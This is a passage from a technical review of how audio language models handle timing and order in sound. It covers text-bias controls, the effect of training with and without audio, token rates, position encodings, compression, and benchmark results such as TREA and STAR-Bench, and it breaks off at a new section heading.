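The controls described so far all remove the sound. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) kept the sound and added a written description that was true, false or irrelevant. They warned the models that the description might be inaccurate. Their 3,000 examples covered everyday sounds, emotion in speech, and noises such as coughs.

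Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds correctly when it was given no text description, but 1.5% when it was given a false one. An irrelevant description lowered its score only to 75.5%, so extra text by itself was not the main problem. False descriptions affected Audio Flamingo 2 less, lowering its score from 68.0% to 35.3%.

This control measures whether a model follows the sound or the text when the two conflict. A model that follows the text may still be able to use the sound. Qwen2-Audio clearly could, since it did well until the false text appeared. The false descriptions also state a wrong answer outright, which makes the test harsher than most real situations.

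Warning Qwen2-Audio about its bias towards text left its accuracy on these questions below 20%. Fine-tuning (further training) on 1,000 conflicting examples raised its accuracy with false descriptions to 42.1%, but lowered its accuracy with true ones from 100% to 90.9%. The model may have learned partly to rely less on text. Wang and colleagues could tell from its hidden states, with up to 98% accuracy, whether a description was true or false. They conclude that the model detects the conflict but doesn't use that information when it answers. However, the hidden states may have differed because of how the false descriptions were worded, not because the descriptions conflicted with the audio.

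*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) found text bias in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox across eight languages. The strength of the bias varies by task. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Audio followed a wrong written label for a speaker's emotion 45 to 99% of the time, depending on where the label stood in the prompt, but followed a wrong label for the spoken language only 10 to 27% of the time. Models seem to rely on text mainly when they are unsure of the sound.

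A test can also change the sound and leave the text alone. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, mixed two or three everyday sounds into four-second clips and asked eight open models whether a particular sound was present. They then deleted one sound at a time. A model that detects a creaking door should be more confident of its presence in every version with the creak than in the version without it.

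Most of the 18,911 correct answers depended on the right sound, but 6.3% failed this check. In one clip, Qwen3-Omni's confidence that the clip contained a creak fell further when the researchers deleted the footsteps than when they deleted the creak. The failure rate rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the target sound became quieter relative to the others. The models still answered yes in 27.3% of cases after the sound was deleted. An equivalent test of timing would move a sound instead of deleting it.

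### Whether training needs audio

If a test rewards knowledge from text, a model can improve on it without learning anything about sound. Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-R1*, checked this by fine-tuning two audio models with and without audio. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training strengthens those that turn out right. One set of questions, AVQA, came with recordings. The other, ARC-Easy, consisted of written science questions. The scores, in per cent, are for the original version of MMAU's test-mini sample:

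| Fine-tuning | Qwen2-Audio, tested with audio | Qwen2-Audio, without | Qwen2.5-Omni, tested with audio | Qwen2.5-Omni, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 30.5 | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| AVQA with audio | 63.2 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| AVQA, text only | 58.8 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| ARC-Easy, text only | 60.2 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Training Qwen2.5-Omni on written science questions worked almost as well as training it on questions with recordings. The difference was 0.4 points, or four questions out of 1,000. Including audio in training helped Qwen2-Audio more, but training without audio still produced most of the improvement.

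These results don't mean that the models ignore sound when they answer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 16.6 points higher with audio than without it. After fine-tuning with recordings, the difference was 16.9 points. Fine-tuning hardly changed how much the audio helped, but it improved the model's score from the text alone.

In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much the same with four training methods. In the largest case, Qwen2-Audio gained 14.8 points on MMAU. It still gained 11.2 points when they tested it with silence in place of the audio. When they replaced every training recording with silence and tested on real audio, it gained 7.6 points.

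Some of the gain from training is just learning to take the test. Before training, 17.2% of Qwen2-Audio's answers on MMAU weren't among the options, and training cut this to 7.6%. When the researchers removed the options and asked for answers in the model's own words, most of the gains disappeared. MMAR appears to depend more on real sound, since training on recordings added 7.2 points there and training on silence added only 2.1.

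### What happens when researchers remove the easy questions

One remedy is to remove every question that a model can answer without sound. He et al. applied this idea to AudioMCQ, their collection of 571,118 training questions. They gave three models silence instead of the audio and set aside any question that at least two of them answered correctly.

The filter changed the mix of questions. It kept 73.3% of the timing questions but only 24.5% of those from CompA-R, a set that focuses on reasoning. Timing questions rose from 5.8% to about 9.5% of the collection, while CompA-R fell from 34.5% to about 19%. A model could therefore do worse on the filtered questions because they require more use of the audio, or because it is better at reasoning than at timing.

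Lucky guesses also cause the filter to remove some questions that need the recording. If three models guess randomly and independently among four options, at least two will be right about 16% of the time. Filtering did not reliably train models to use the audio either. Chen and colleagues tested a model whose last stage of training used only questions that passed the filter. It had gained 5.0 points on MMAU with audio and 6.4 with silence.

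Zang and colleagues kept the questions in MuChoMusic, a music test on which text-only models had scored up to 56.4%, but replaced the wrong options with ones that a language model rated as likely. That model's average probability for the right answer fell from 57% to 14%, which is lower than blind guessing would give. Text-only models' scores fell to about chance, as intended, but the new test over-represents cases where the likely answer is wrong. In ordinary recordings the likely answer is often right, and a good listener should use knowledge of what is likely as well as the sound.

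Captions can contain too little information or too much. "An alarm beeps and someone walks quickly" doesn't show whether the footsteps came before the alarm. If a model can answer a question about the order from the recording but not from this caption, the result shows that the caption left out the order. A caption with times might have been enough. But if the caption writer has seen the question, the caption may state the answer.

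In *SKAD*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write notes on the relevant sounds after seeing the question and the answer options. The models then reasoned from the notes and the recording together, and the method favoured words that the recording made more likely than the notes alone did. On MMAU, MMAR and MMSU, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Writing the notes may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that even notes written for a particular question leave out useful information in the sound.

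## How a recording becomes tokens, and what happens to its timing

Each step in turning a recording into audio tokens can discard some timing detail. Audio Flamingo Next, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, and Qwen3.5-Omni start this process the same way but produce very different numbers of tokens.

### From waveform to tokens

Both models first convert the recording to 16,000 measurements a second. This removes sound above 8,000 hertz but hardly affects timing, since the measurements are a sixteenth of a millisecond apart. The five-minute kitchen recording becomes 4.8 million numbers, far too many for a language model.

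Both models then convert the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of its energy at each frequency over time. They analyse 25-millisecond slices that start 10 milliseconds apart, and describe each slice with 128 numbers, one per frequency band. Two clicks a few milliseconds apart blur together at this point, but a 0.2-second knock still covers about 20 slices.

The encoder then shortens the sequence. In Audio Flamingo Next, it produces 50 vectors a second, which a pooling layer combines in pairs to give 25 tokens a second. Qwen3.5-Omni shortens the spectrogram 16-fold, to 6.25 tokens a second. SALMONN, an older open model, turns 30 seconds of sound into only 88 tokens, or about three a second (Chaichana, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Audio Context for Long-Form Understanding in Large Audio-Language Models*).

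| Model | Tokens per second | Time per token | Five minutes | One hour | A 0.2-second knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 25 | 40 ms | 7,500 | 90,000 | 5 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 6.25 | 160 ms | 1,875 | 22,500 | 1.25 tokens |
| SALMONN | 2.9 | 341 ms | 880 | 10,560 | 0.6 tokens |

In Qwen3.5-Omni, the knock spans two or three tokens, each of which also covers any other sound in its 160 milliseconds. A token is a long list of numbers, and some of them could encode exactly when the knock began within that window. But the Qwen team trained the encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text from a speech recogniser, which does little to make it preserve that timing.

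Coarse tokens can't explain the timing errors researchers have measured. A token of 160 milliseconds is shorter than the 200-millisecond tolerance in the DCASE challenge. Audio Flamingo Next has much finer tokens, yet its average error in Primus and Widmer's tests was 6.5 seconds, or about 160 tokens.

### Encoder windows

Inside the encoder, each vector can draw on the others in the same window, so a token can contain information from outside its own 40 or 160 milliseconds. Audio Flamingo Next uses separate 30-second windows, a length that comes from Whisper. The kitchen recording fills ten of them. The tap runs from 0:20 to 1:05, so its sound falls into three windows, which the encoder processes independently. The language model has to infer that the sound in all three comes from a single run of the tap.

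In Whisper-style encoders, position numbering also restarts with each window. Beeps at 0:05 and 3:05 in a recording get the same position in the encoder, and only the language model's own position numbering distinguishes them.

Other encoders work in much shorter windows. In *Heard But Not Said*, Shin (2026) compared seven open models on music with several instruments, including Qwen3-Omni with one-second windows, two MOSS models with four-second windows and three models with 30-second windows. Some descriptions listed the instruments playing, such as only piano and bass. Others described a change, such as the guitar dropping out, which nobody can verify without hearing what came before.

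Each model judged two-second segments, with up to eight seconds of the preceding music. Shin used these judgements to pick the most likely place in the track, supplied the correct length, and counted a prediction as right if its IoU with the true span was at least 0.5. Always guessing the best fixed position would score 10%. With eight seconds of preceding music, Qwen3-Omni's score on changes rose from 11.8% to 26.8%. Two other models with short windows also improved, but the three models with 30-second windows did not. Audio Flamingo 3's score on recognising what was playing fell from 22.6% to 10.7%.

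Shin suggests that padding may be responsible. These encoders pad every input to 30 seconds, so the model has to find the relevant two seconds inside a much longer frame. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training. MOSS-Audio improved on changes and MOSS-Music barely did, although they have the same encoder, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

### Why position is not clock time

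The connector in Audio Flamingo Next converts each token separately and leaves the order and spacing alone. The language model then needs some way to represent that order. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors for each token by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares a token at position m with one at position n, the result depends on the distance between them:

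score(m, n) = qₘᵀ R(n − m) kₙ

Here q and k are the two vectors that attention compares, and R is the rotation for the distance n − m. That distance is measured in tokens, not seconds. A hundred tokens cover 4 seconds of audio in Audio Flamingo Next and 16 seconds in Qwen3.5-Omni.

The smoke alarm in the kitchen starts at 3:05, about 4,625 tokens into the recording at the higher rate and 1,156 at the lower one. To give the time, a model has to find the right token, know how far it is from the start, convert that distance into seconds and write the result in digits. The tokens don't provide this conversion. *GigaChat Audio* (Kutsakov, Sadovina and colleagues, 2026) calls this the core difficulty in getting reliable times from long recordings.

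Primus and Widmer trained a small network to estimate the time of a sound's midpoint from the representation of the sound's name. In 30-second scenes, the estimates were off by about 3.5 to 4 seconds. Always guessing the middle of the scene would be off by about 7.5 seconds if the sounds were spread evenly, so the representation contains some timing information, but not much.

The position was also relative to the length of the recording. In real home recordings of different lengths, the fraction elapsed accounted for 43 to 53% of the variation Primus and Widmer examined in the representations, depending on the model. The number of seconds elapsed accounted for only 19 to 31%. A sound 10 seconds into a 15-second clip therefore tends to be represented like one 20 seconds into a 30-second clip. If the same relative precision held for an hour-long recording, the error would be seven or eight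 minutes, but they tested nothing longer than 30 seconds.

### Positions the model has never seen

Long recordings also cause problems for language models with rotary position embeddings, which fail to generalise beyond the sequence length they were trained on (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023, *YaRN*). For audio, the relevant length can be much shorter than the language model's full context, because training may have placed audio tokens only in the first few hundred positions.

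Chaichana and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-Audio, whose training clips were typically 30 seconds or shorter. On four-option questions, it scored 76% for two-minute recordings, 55% for five minutes and 22% for ten minutes. They then changed only the position encoding, compressing the positions of the longer recordings into the range the model could handle. For example, if each step normally turns a vector by 10 degrees, turning it by 5 degrees fits twice as many tokens into the same range. Accuracy at ten minutes rose to 48% without further training.

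The recording and the model's weights were the same in both cases, so unfamiliar positions caused a good part of the failure. The context limit may also have contributed, since ten minutes of audio is 15,000 tokens for Qwen2-Audio and Shin gives the model's context limit as about 8,000.

Squeezing positions can also lower accuracy. Shrinking all positions evenly, including those of the text, to fit the original 30-second range cut the two-minute score from 76% to 8%. Chaichana and colleagues got better results by varying the positions during fine-tuning to imitate recordings of many lengths. This raised accuracy at ten minutes to 75%, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning.

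### Two ways to give a model a clock

Audio Flamingo Next uses Rotary Time Embeddings, which set the angle of rotation by a token's timestamp instead of its position in the row. *OMCAT* (2024) introduced the method for video with sound and compared it to the hands of a clock, which turn at different speeds. Leaving out the different speeds, the change is from

θᵢ = −2πi  to  θᵢ = −2πτᵢ

where i is the token's index and τᵢ its time in seconds. This matters a lot for video, where the gap between frames can vary. Audio tokens, however, arrive every 40 milliseconds, so τᵢ = 0.04i and the new formula simply divides every angle by 25. It contains no information about the recording that the index lacked. It may still help, because smaller angles keep a long recording closer to the range the model knows, much like squeezing the positions.

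*Audio Flamingo Next* describes these embeddings as a core component but does not compare the model with a version that lacks them. The model scored 73.9 on LongAudioBench, a set of questions about long recordings, while Audio Flamingo 3 scored 68.6. But the newer model also trained on far more long audio, which could easily explain the difference.

*OMCAT* compared ordinary rotary positions with time-based ones in a model that took both video and sound. The time-based positions raised accuracy from 16.5% to 19.0% on questions about one set of videos and from 13.3% to 16.9% on another. When the model had to find the right span in a video, the share of answers with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 30.7% to 32.3%, but the share reaching 0.7 fell from 16.1% to 15.9%. The model received only five three-second pieces of audio from each video, so these results are weak evidence about timing within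 a continuous recording.

There is stronger evidence that a model needs some form of position information. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) reports that removing rotary positions from the layers that process the audio lowered the LongAudioBench score from 6.4 to 4.3 and the MMAU score from 69.0 to 59.1. Removing those layers altogether gave an MMAU score of 59.0, so without positions they contributed almost nothing on that test.

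Qwen3.5-Omni gives each audio token its own position number and inserts written timestamps at random intervals. The Qwen team says its previous model tied position numbers to time, which left large gaps between the numbers in long videos and required training examples spread evenly over many frame rates. Written timestamps let a model count tokens from the last timestamp instead of from the start of the recording.

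The Qwen team reports no test with the timestamps removed either. The most relevant result is on SongFormBench, which tests how well a model locates the boundaries between sections of a song. On one of its two sets of songs, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 72.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.8 when boundaries had to be within half a second of the right place. With a tolerance of three seconds, the scores were 85.3 and 77.9. Qwen's lead is larger at the stricter tolerance, as one would expect if the timestamps helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to prove that they did.

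Kutsakov and colleagues directly compared versions of their model trained with and without written time markers. On recordings of 20 to 40 minutes, the average IoU was 0.54 with one marker a minute and 0.14 with none.

Developers can also add timing information to the audio tokens. *TEMPO* (2026) does this in the connector of Audio Flamingo 3, where the original position codes count frames rather than elapsed seconds. *Listening Between the Frames* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimeAudio, a model that combines time-aware encoding of the sound with special time markers.

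### What compression does to brief sounds

In standard attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Five minutes at 25 tokens a second requires about 56 million comparisons (7,500²) in each attention head. An hour requires 8.1 billion, which is 144 times as many for 12 times the audio. At Qwen3.5-Omni's lower rate, an hour requires about 506 million. Its language model also replaces part of the attention with a mechanism that needs less computation.

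Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove tokens after the encoder produces them. *Locality Matters for Training-Free Audio Token Compression in Audio-Language Models* (Luo, Liang and Hu, 2026) distinguishes pooling, pruning and merging, which affect timing differently.

Pooling averages fixed groups of neighbouring tokens. If a click occupies one token and pooling averages it with three others, the click makes up only a quarter of the result, and its position is known only to within four tokens.

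Pruning keeps the tokens that seem most important and deletes the rest. *OmniScope* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps in the timeline. If the model renumbers the remaining tokens, the distance between two of them no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of time.

Merging averages tokens that resemble each other. In the kitchen, the door closes at 0:08 and again at 4:30, and the two sounds are probably very similar. Merging without regard to time could combine them, which would make the count of door closings wrong. *OmniScope* allows merging only within the same second, and Luo and colleagues allow it only between tokens that are close together.

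Luo and colleagues found little difference between local and unrestricted merging. With a quarter of the tokens left, Qwen2-Audio scored 47.2% on MMAU's test-mini sample with local merging and 47.7% with unrestricted merging, down from 55.4% without compression. With 1,000 questions, a half-point gap could easily be due to chance. MMAU is also poorly suited to showing the benefit of local merging, since few of its questions depend on keeping similar sounds apart.

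Compression generally harms fine detail long before it harms the gist. In *AudioTETRIS*, Sajid, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) removed 75% of Qwen2-Audio's audio tokens, keeping those where the encoder's output changed most from one token to the next. The word error rate in transcription rose from 4.6% to 8.5%, but accuracy on MMAU stayed within two points of its original level. When they removed the same share of tokens at random, the word error rate was 31.6%. Their method should preserve knocks well, because they start abruptly, but it may make it harder to judge how long a steady sizzle lasted, because it thins out the stretches where nothing changes.

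He, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AudioMarathon*, removed 90% of the tokens from recordings of up to five minutes. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B transcribed 94.7% of words correctly before the removal, but 3.5% or less afterwards under three of the four pruning methods. Its score on multiple-choice questions about sound events fell only from 70.2 to between 64.5 and 66.8, even when the tokens were removed at random.

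Simple probability can explain this pattern. If each token has a 90% chance of deletion, all five tokens of a 0.2-second knock disappear 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The smoke alarm lasts 20 seconds and takes up 500 tokens, so some of it is practically certain to survive. Real pruning methods aren't usually random, and neighbouring tokens may hold traces of the knock. But a long sound still has far more chances to remain recognisable, so losing brief sounds will hardly change the score on a test that is mostly about prominent ones.

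### The length a model accepts and the length it can use

Published input limits differ enormously:

| Model | Longest audio input |
|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | about 10 minutes |
| Music Flamingo | 20 minutes |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 30 minutes |
| GigaChat Audio | 2 hours |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | more than 10 hours |

The first two figures come from *Music Flamingo* (2025). Such limits mean different things for different models. Audio Flamingo Next can hold 128,000 tokens, enough for nearly an hour and a half of sound, but its longest training recordings lasted 30 minutes. The developers started with clips of 30 seconds and raised the maximum to one, ten and finally 30 minutes. Qwen3.5-Omni's ten-hour limit is close to what fits in its context, since 262,144 tokens at 6.25 a second would last 11.7 hours. The Qwen team trained on sequences of that many tokens in the final stage of pretraining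 and reports that this improved long-input understanding, but none of the audio benchmarks in its report uses recordings close to ten hours long.

A model can accept a long recording and still be very poor at locating anything in it. In tests by Kutsakov and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni had an average IoU of 0.47 on recordings of up to a minute, but 0.04 on recordings of 20 to 40 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56 on the same long recordings, so the task was possible. TimeAudio often wrote unreadable timestamps on audio longer than two minutes, despite its special time encoding.

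Usable length also depends on the question. A model may summarise a half-hour conversation well because the main topic comes up repeatedly, but still miss a single knock. The Audio Flamingo Next paper acknowledges that its model, which supports 30 minutes of audio, has trouble when the evidence is sparse or far apart.

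## Order, onset and duration in short recordings

Models can fail on long recordings for reasons that have little to do with understanding time, such as token positions that did not occur in training. Clips of 30 seconds or less avoid most of these problems. On such clips, models are often fairly good at telling which of two sounds came first, but much worse at judging how long a sound lasted. Their accuracy on order also varies a lot from test to test, and they seem to fail at it in music, where instruments play at the same time.

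### Everyday sounds in a row

In *Benchmarking and Confidence Evaluation of LALMs For Temporal Reasoning*, Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025) introduced TREA, the older test on which ordering was relatively easy. They combined several five-second recordings from ESC-50 into each clip, so they knew exactly where each sound came. The test has 600 four-option questions, 200 each on order, duration and count.

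An order question might ask which sound came after the opening of a can. No sound occurs twice in these clips, so there is only one right answer. For the duration questions, the researchers discarded silent stretches of each recording and made sure the longest sound was clearly longer than the others. A count question might ask how many different sound sources the clip contains. A model could answer this by naming the sounds, without keeping the tally over time that it would need to count how often a door closed.

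The scores, in per cent, were:

| | Duration | Order | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.2 | 98.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 38.5 | 61.0 | 31.0 |
| SALMONN | 42.0 | 34.0 | 20.5 |
| WavLLM | 29.5 | 32.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading SALMONN's captions | 47.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 |
| Random guessing | 27.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 |

Six people each answered 15 questions per task, for 90 answers per task, and together made only one mistake on order. The models' scores have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is too wide to rank Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN on duration. Qwen2-Audio's scores on order and duration differ by well over that margin.

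A two-choice test in *ReasonAudio* (2026) gives better evidence that a model can hear the order of sounds. The model gets a description and two clips that both contain the sounds described, but only one clip matches the whole description. A model that could only name the sounds would get half the answers right. Qwen2.5-Omni got 85% right when the description specified an order. On duration, it scored below 50%. The paper's averages imply 45%, which can't be distinguished from guessing with only 40 questions per category. People scored 97.5% on duration.

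Results on order are less encouraging for music. *Don't CLAP* (2026) made two versions of each piece by muting parts of its separate instrument tracks, so that a different instrument started first in each. It then tested whether models rated the correct description above the incorrect one for each version. Each description was correct for one version and incorrect for the other, so a model couldn't do better by favouring the instrument that usually starts. All the models scored between 49.7% and 53.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most were built to match music with text, but the models tested also included the audio language model Qwen2-Audio.

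Qwen2-Audio had done better at the same kind of comparison on real recordings, so the edited audio may have caused some of the difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the model can order sounds that follow one another, as in TREA, but not sounds that start a moment apart and then overlap. If so, the tap and the alarm in the kitchen recording would be easy to order, but the alarm and the footsteps would be hard.

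### Whether the same question gets the same answer

Bhattacharya and colleagues also altered their questions in ways that should not change the right answer. They reworded the text, inserted silence between sounds and made some sounds louder or softer. For duration questions, they also shuffled the sounds, and for order questions, they changed how long the sounds lasted. They took 15 questions from each task and made 60 versions of each question, or 2,700 versions in all.

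For a question x with N altered versions, they defined the model's uncertainty as the share of versions on which its answer M changes:

U(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x)]

The term in brackets counts as 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. The table gives accuracy on the altered versions and the average uncertainty, both in per cent:

| | Duration: right / changed | Order: right / changed | Count: right / changed |
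|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.7 / 31.1 | 49.3 / 23.0 | 16.6 / 24.4 |
| SALMONN | 46.2 / 24.3 | 41.0 / 33.2 | 17.3 / 7.0 |
| Llama, reading SALMONN's captions | 52.4 / 41.9 | 63.8 / 26.7 | 51.7 / 53.2 |

SALMONN's answers on counting were the most stable in the table and among the least accurate. SALMONN changed only 7% of its answers and got 17.3% right, which is worse than guessing. Llama with SALMONN's captions was much more accurate on counting but changed over half its answers, perhaps because SALMONN's description of the clip varied with each alteration. A model that always picked option B would have an uncertainty of zero, so uncertainty is informative only alongside accuracy. The accuracy figures come from just 15 original questions per task, so they are weak evidence of whether the alterations made the questions harder.

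A second measure compares the model's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen answer, with how often it is right. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For Qwen2-Audio, this calibration error was about 27 percentage points on order and duration and 60 on counting. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on counting was about 77%, but only 17% of its answers were right. Users could not rely on such a model's confidence to filter out wrong answers.

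### Putting three pieces back in order

*STAR-Bench* splits short recordings into three pieces, shuffles them and tests whether models can restore the original order. This is harder than hearing which sound came first, because the order is no longer in the input. The model has to infer it from how each piece sounds and how such events normally unfold.

In one example, the pieces are telephone key presses, the ringing tone and someone saying "Hello?" Gemini 2.5 Pro put them in the right order. GPT-4o Audio mistook the key presses for a busy signal. Qwen2.5-Omni roughly recognised all three pieces but placed the key presses after the "Hello?"

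About half of the 900 questions cover continuous processes. Some involve a moving source, such as a passing car, which gets louder and then softer while its pitch drops. Others involve something that changes in place, such as water filling a glass or a bell dying away. The remaining questions cover sequences of separate events, including operating an appliance, everyday routines such as brushing teeth, and events with consequences, such as an explosion followed by breaking glass.

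The researchers tested 16 open models and three closed ones, with each question in three different shuffles. GPT-4o Audio got each question only once because of the cost. Scores are in per cent:

| | Continuous processes | Event sequences | Overall | Right in all three shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.1 | 85.5 | 88.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 62.7 | 58.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 6.6 |
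| GPT-4o Audio | 15.9 | 23.6 | 19.4 | – |
| MiMo-Audio (Xiaomi), the best open model | 18.2 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.3 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 0.8 |
| Random guessing | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

Three pieces can be ordered in six ways, but the chance level is one in seven, probably because the questions also offer "unable to determine", as others in the benchmark do. One open model, BAT, scored exactly zero. Guessing would almost never score zero over 900 questions, so BAT probably failed to give usable answers.

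Gemini 2.5 Pro got all three shuffles of a question right 34.9% of the time. That figure would be close to its overall score of 58.5% if it got each question either right in every shuffle or wrong in every shuffle, and 20% if its successes were independent from one shuffle to the next. Some of its correct answers evidently depended on which piece came first in the input.

The measured gap between people and models may be somewhat too large, because the test includes only questions that at least two-thirds of the experts answered correctly. This filter removed questions that people find hard but kept those that are hard only for models. The human score of 88% comes from students who had no part in making the test, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to choose the recordings, which may have favoured ones it could interpret. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points, let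 alone the near-chance scores of the open models.

Those near-chance scores may not be due to a poor sense of time. In one variation, the researchers supplied the complete recording along with the three pieces, so a model only had to find where each piece belonged. Gemini 2.5 Pro then got 99% right, but the open models hardly improved. *STAR-Bench* concludes that open models can't effectively compare several pieces of audio. If so, their scores on the original task are weak evidence of whether they can recognise how a bell fades. Audio Flamingo 3 was at a further disadvantage because it can't take several clips at once. The researchers joined the pieces for it, with two seconds of silence between them.

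Later results suggest a narrower explanation. *Audio-R1* (Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni a reference clip and two others, and asked which were exact copies of the reference. The model was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It can therefore compare clips, at least when their content differs, as it usually did when a clip wasn't a copy. Finding where a piece belongs within a longer recording is harder because all its parts sound related.

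Jeong and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni on their own reordering task, with three segments of one recording and four possible answers. It scored 27.3%, barely above chance. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the reordering task and two others, including the one with copies. Its reordering score on recordings outside the training set rose to 59.7%. Ordinary supervised training on the same examples raised it to 71.4%. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the audio tokens must already have contained enough information for these answers, which the original model wasn't using.

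Much of that information was probably in the words. The training recordings were mostly speech, and the instructions are to transcribe each segment and look for links, such as a question and its answer. Those steps would not help with the sound of pouring water. The reinforcement learning did raise Qwen2.5-Omni's score on MMAU's temporal-reasoning questions by 18 points, but there are only 56 such questions, so the gain is about ten questions.

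Models can also get questions about order wrong for reasons unrelated to time. In one case, the trained model correctly wrote that the segments belonged in the order 2, 1, 3, but then chose the letter for 2, 3, 1.

*STAR-Bench* sorted 200 wrong answers from three models by hand, half from questions about time and half from questions about space. On the reordering task, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors came from failing to pick up fine detail in the sound, while 54% of Qwen2.5-Omni's came from a lack of knowledge about how physical events unfold. If the errors were split evenly among the models, each model's breakdown rests on only about 33 answers. GPT-4o Audio showed more knowledge than Qwen2.5-Omni but sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match its own reasoning.

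### Longer tones and louder tones

*STAR-Bench* also tests simpler hearing with pure tones, so a model can't rely on knowledge of what usually happens. The model receives two tones and selects one of four answers: the first is longer, the second is longer, they are the same length, or it can't tell. The tones differ in length by 0% to 200%, and the smallest nonzero difference is 20%. The loudness test works the same way, with differences of up to 48 decibels.

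Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on duration, close to the human score of 83.3%, but only 33.8% on loudness, where people scored 85.6%. GPT-4o Audio scored 46.5% on duration and 36.0% on loudness, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 38.3% and 39.8%. Chance is 25%. The best loudness score among the models, 45.6%, came from a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that writes out its reasoning, though it was near chance on the reordering task.

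Some of the lowest scores probably come from models giving one answer every time. Ming-Lite-Omni, an open model, scored exactly 16.67% on duration, loudness and pitch. The tests use six levels of difference between tones, and at one level the tones are identical, so a model that always answered "the same" would be right one time in six.

Gemini's score on duration shows that audio language models aren't inherently poor at judging duration. But comparing two isolated tones is far easier than working out how long a tap ran while a pan sizzled. In a real recording, the model first has to separate the sounds and identify where each one begins and ends, which is harder when a sound ends faintly or gradually.

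Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% on recordings of passing cars and planes, compared with 43.7% on processes that change in place, such as pouring and boiling. Its weakness at judging loudness should have hurt it most on the cars and planes, since changes in loudness are a main clue to their movement. The model may rely on the change in pitch instead, or it may track a gradual change better than it compares two separate tones. Either way, its performance on tones doesn't directly predict its performance on real sounds.

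### When a caption replaces the sound

As a control, *STAR-Bench* had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe clips in as much detail as possible and then answer questions from its descriptions alone. Its score dropped by 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, but by 31.5% on the temporal tasks in STAR-Bench. If the last figure is in percentage points, Gemini's score fell from 58.5% to about 27%, which is still nearly twice the chance level.

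Most of what Gemini needs for MMAU and MMAR can apparently be put into a paragraph, while the reordering task depends on details that are hard to describe. Some of the drop may be due to the instructions for the descriptions, which listed speech, music, environmental sounds and anything else noticeable, but not changes in pitch or loudness. A description such as "water pouring into a glass" fits all three pieces of a recording of someone filling a glass. With different instructions, Gemini might have described the rising pitch, and its score might have dropped less.

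Kulkarni and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. On their questions, models usually did better with a caption than with the recording. The clips come from TACOS, a collection of real recordings with timed annotations, in which sounds can overlap or stop and start again. There are 528 questions about which sound starts first, 499 about which ends last and 630 about which lasts longest. The right answer always wins by at least a second, and each clip comes with a general caption. Each cell below gives a model's score with the audio, with the caption, and with both, in per cent:

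| | Earliest start | Latest end | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 58.0 / 61.4 / 68.8 | 60.3 / 56.1 / 62.7 | 59.4 / 55.4 / 67.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.4 / 71.6 / 67.2 | 56.7 / 62.3 / 63.3 | 58.1 / 66.7 / 66.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 50.4 / 68.9 / 62.7 | 51.3 / 59.3 / 59.1 | 54.9 / 66.0 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 30.9 / 63.6 / 63.6 | 28.1 / 46.5 / 46.5 | 32.5 / 58.9 / 58.9 |

The last row may be unreliable because Qwen2-Audio scored the same with silence as with the recordings. Adding the audio to the caption didn't change its scores either. Both results would occur if the recordings never reached the model. However, Qwen2-Audio can detect the order of sounds to some extent, since it scored 61% on TREA's order questions.

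Without that row, the caption beat the audio in seven of nine comparisons. The two exceptions were Kimi-Audio's scores on latest end and longest duration. Kimi-Audio also did better with both inputs than with the better of the two alone, by up to 8 points. The other two models gained almost nothing when the audio was added to the caption, and on earliest start they lost 4 to 6 points. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that models underuse the audio when text is available. That seems right for Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, but not for Kimi-Audio.

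### Whether captions give away the order

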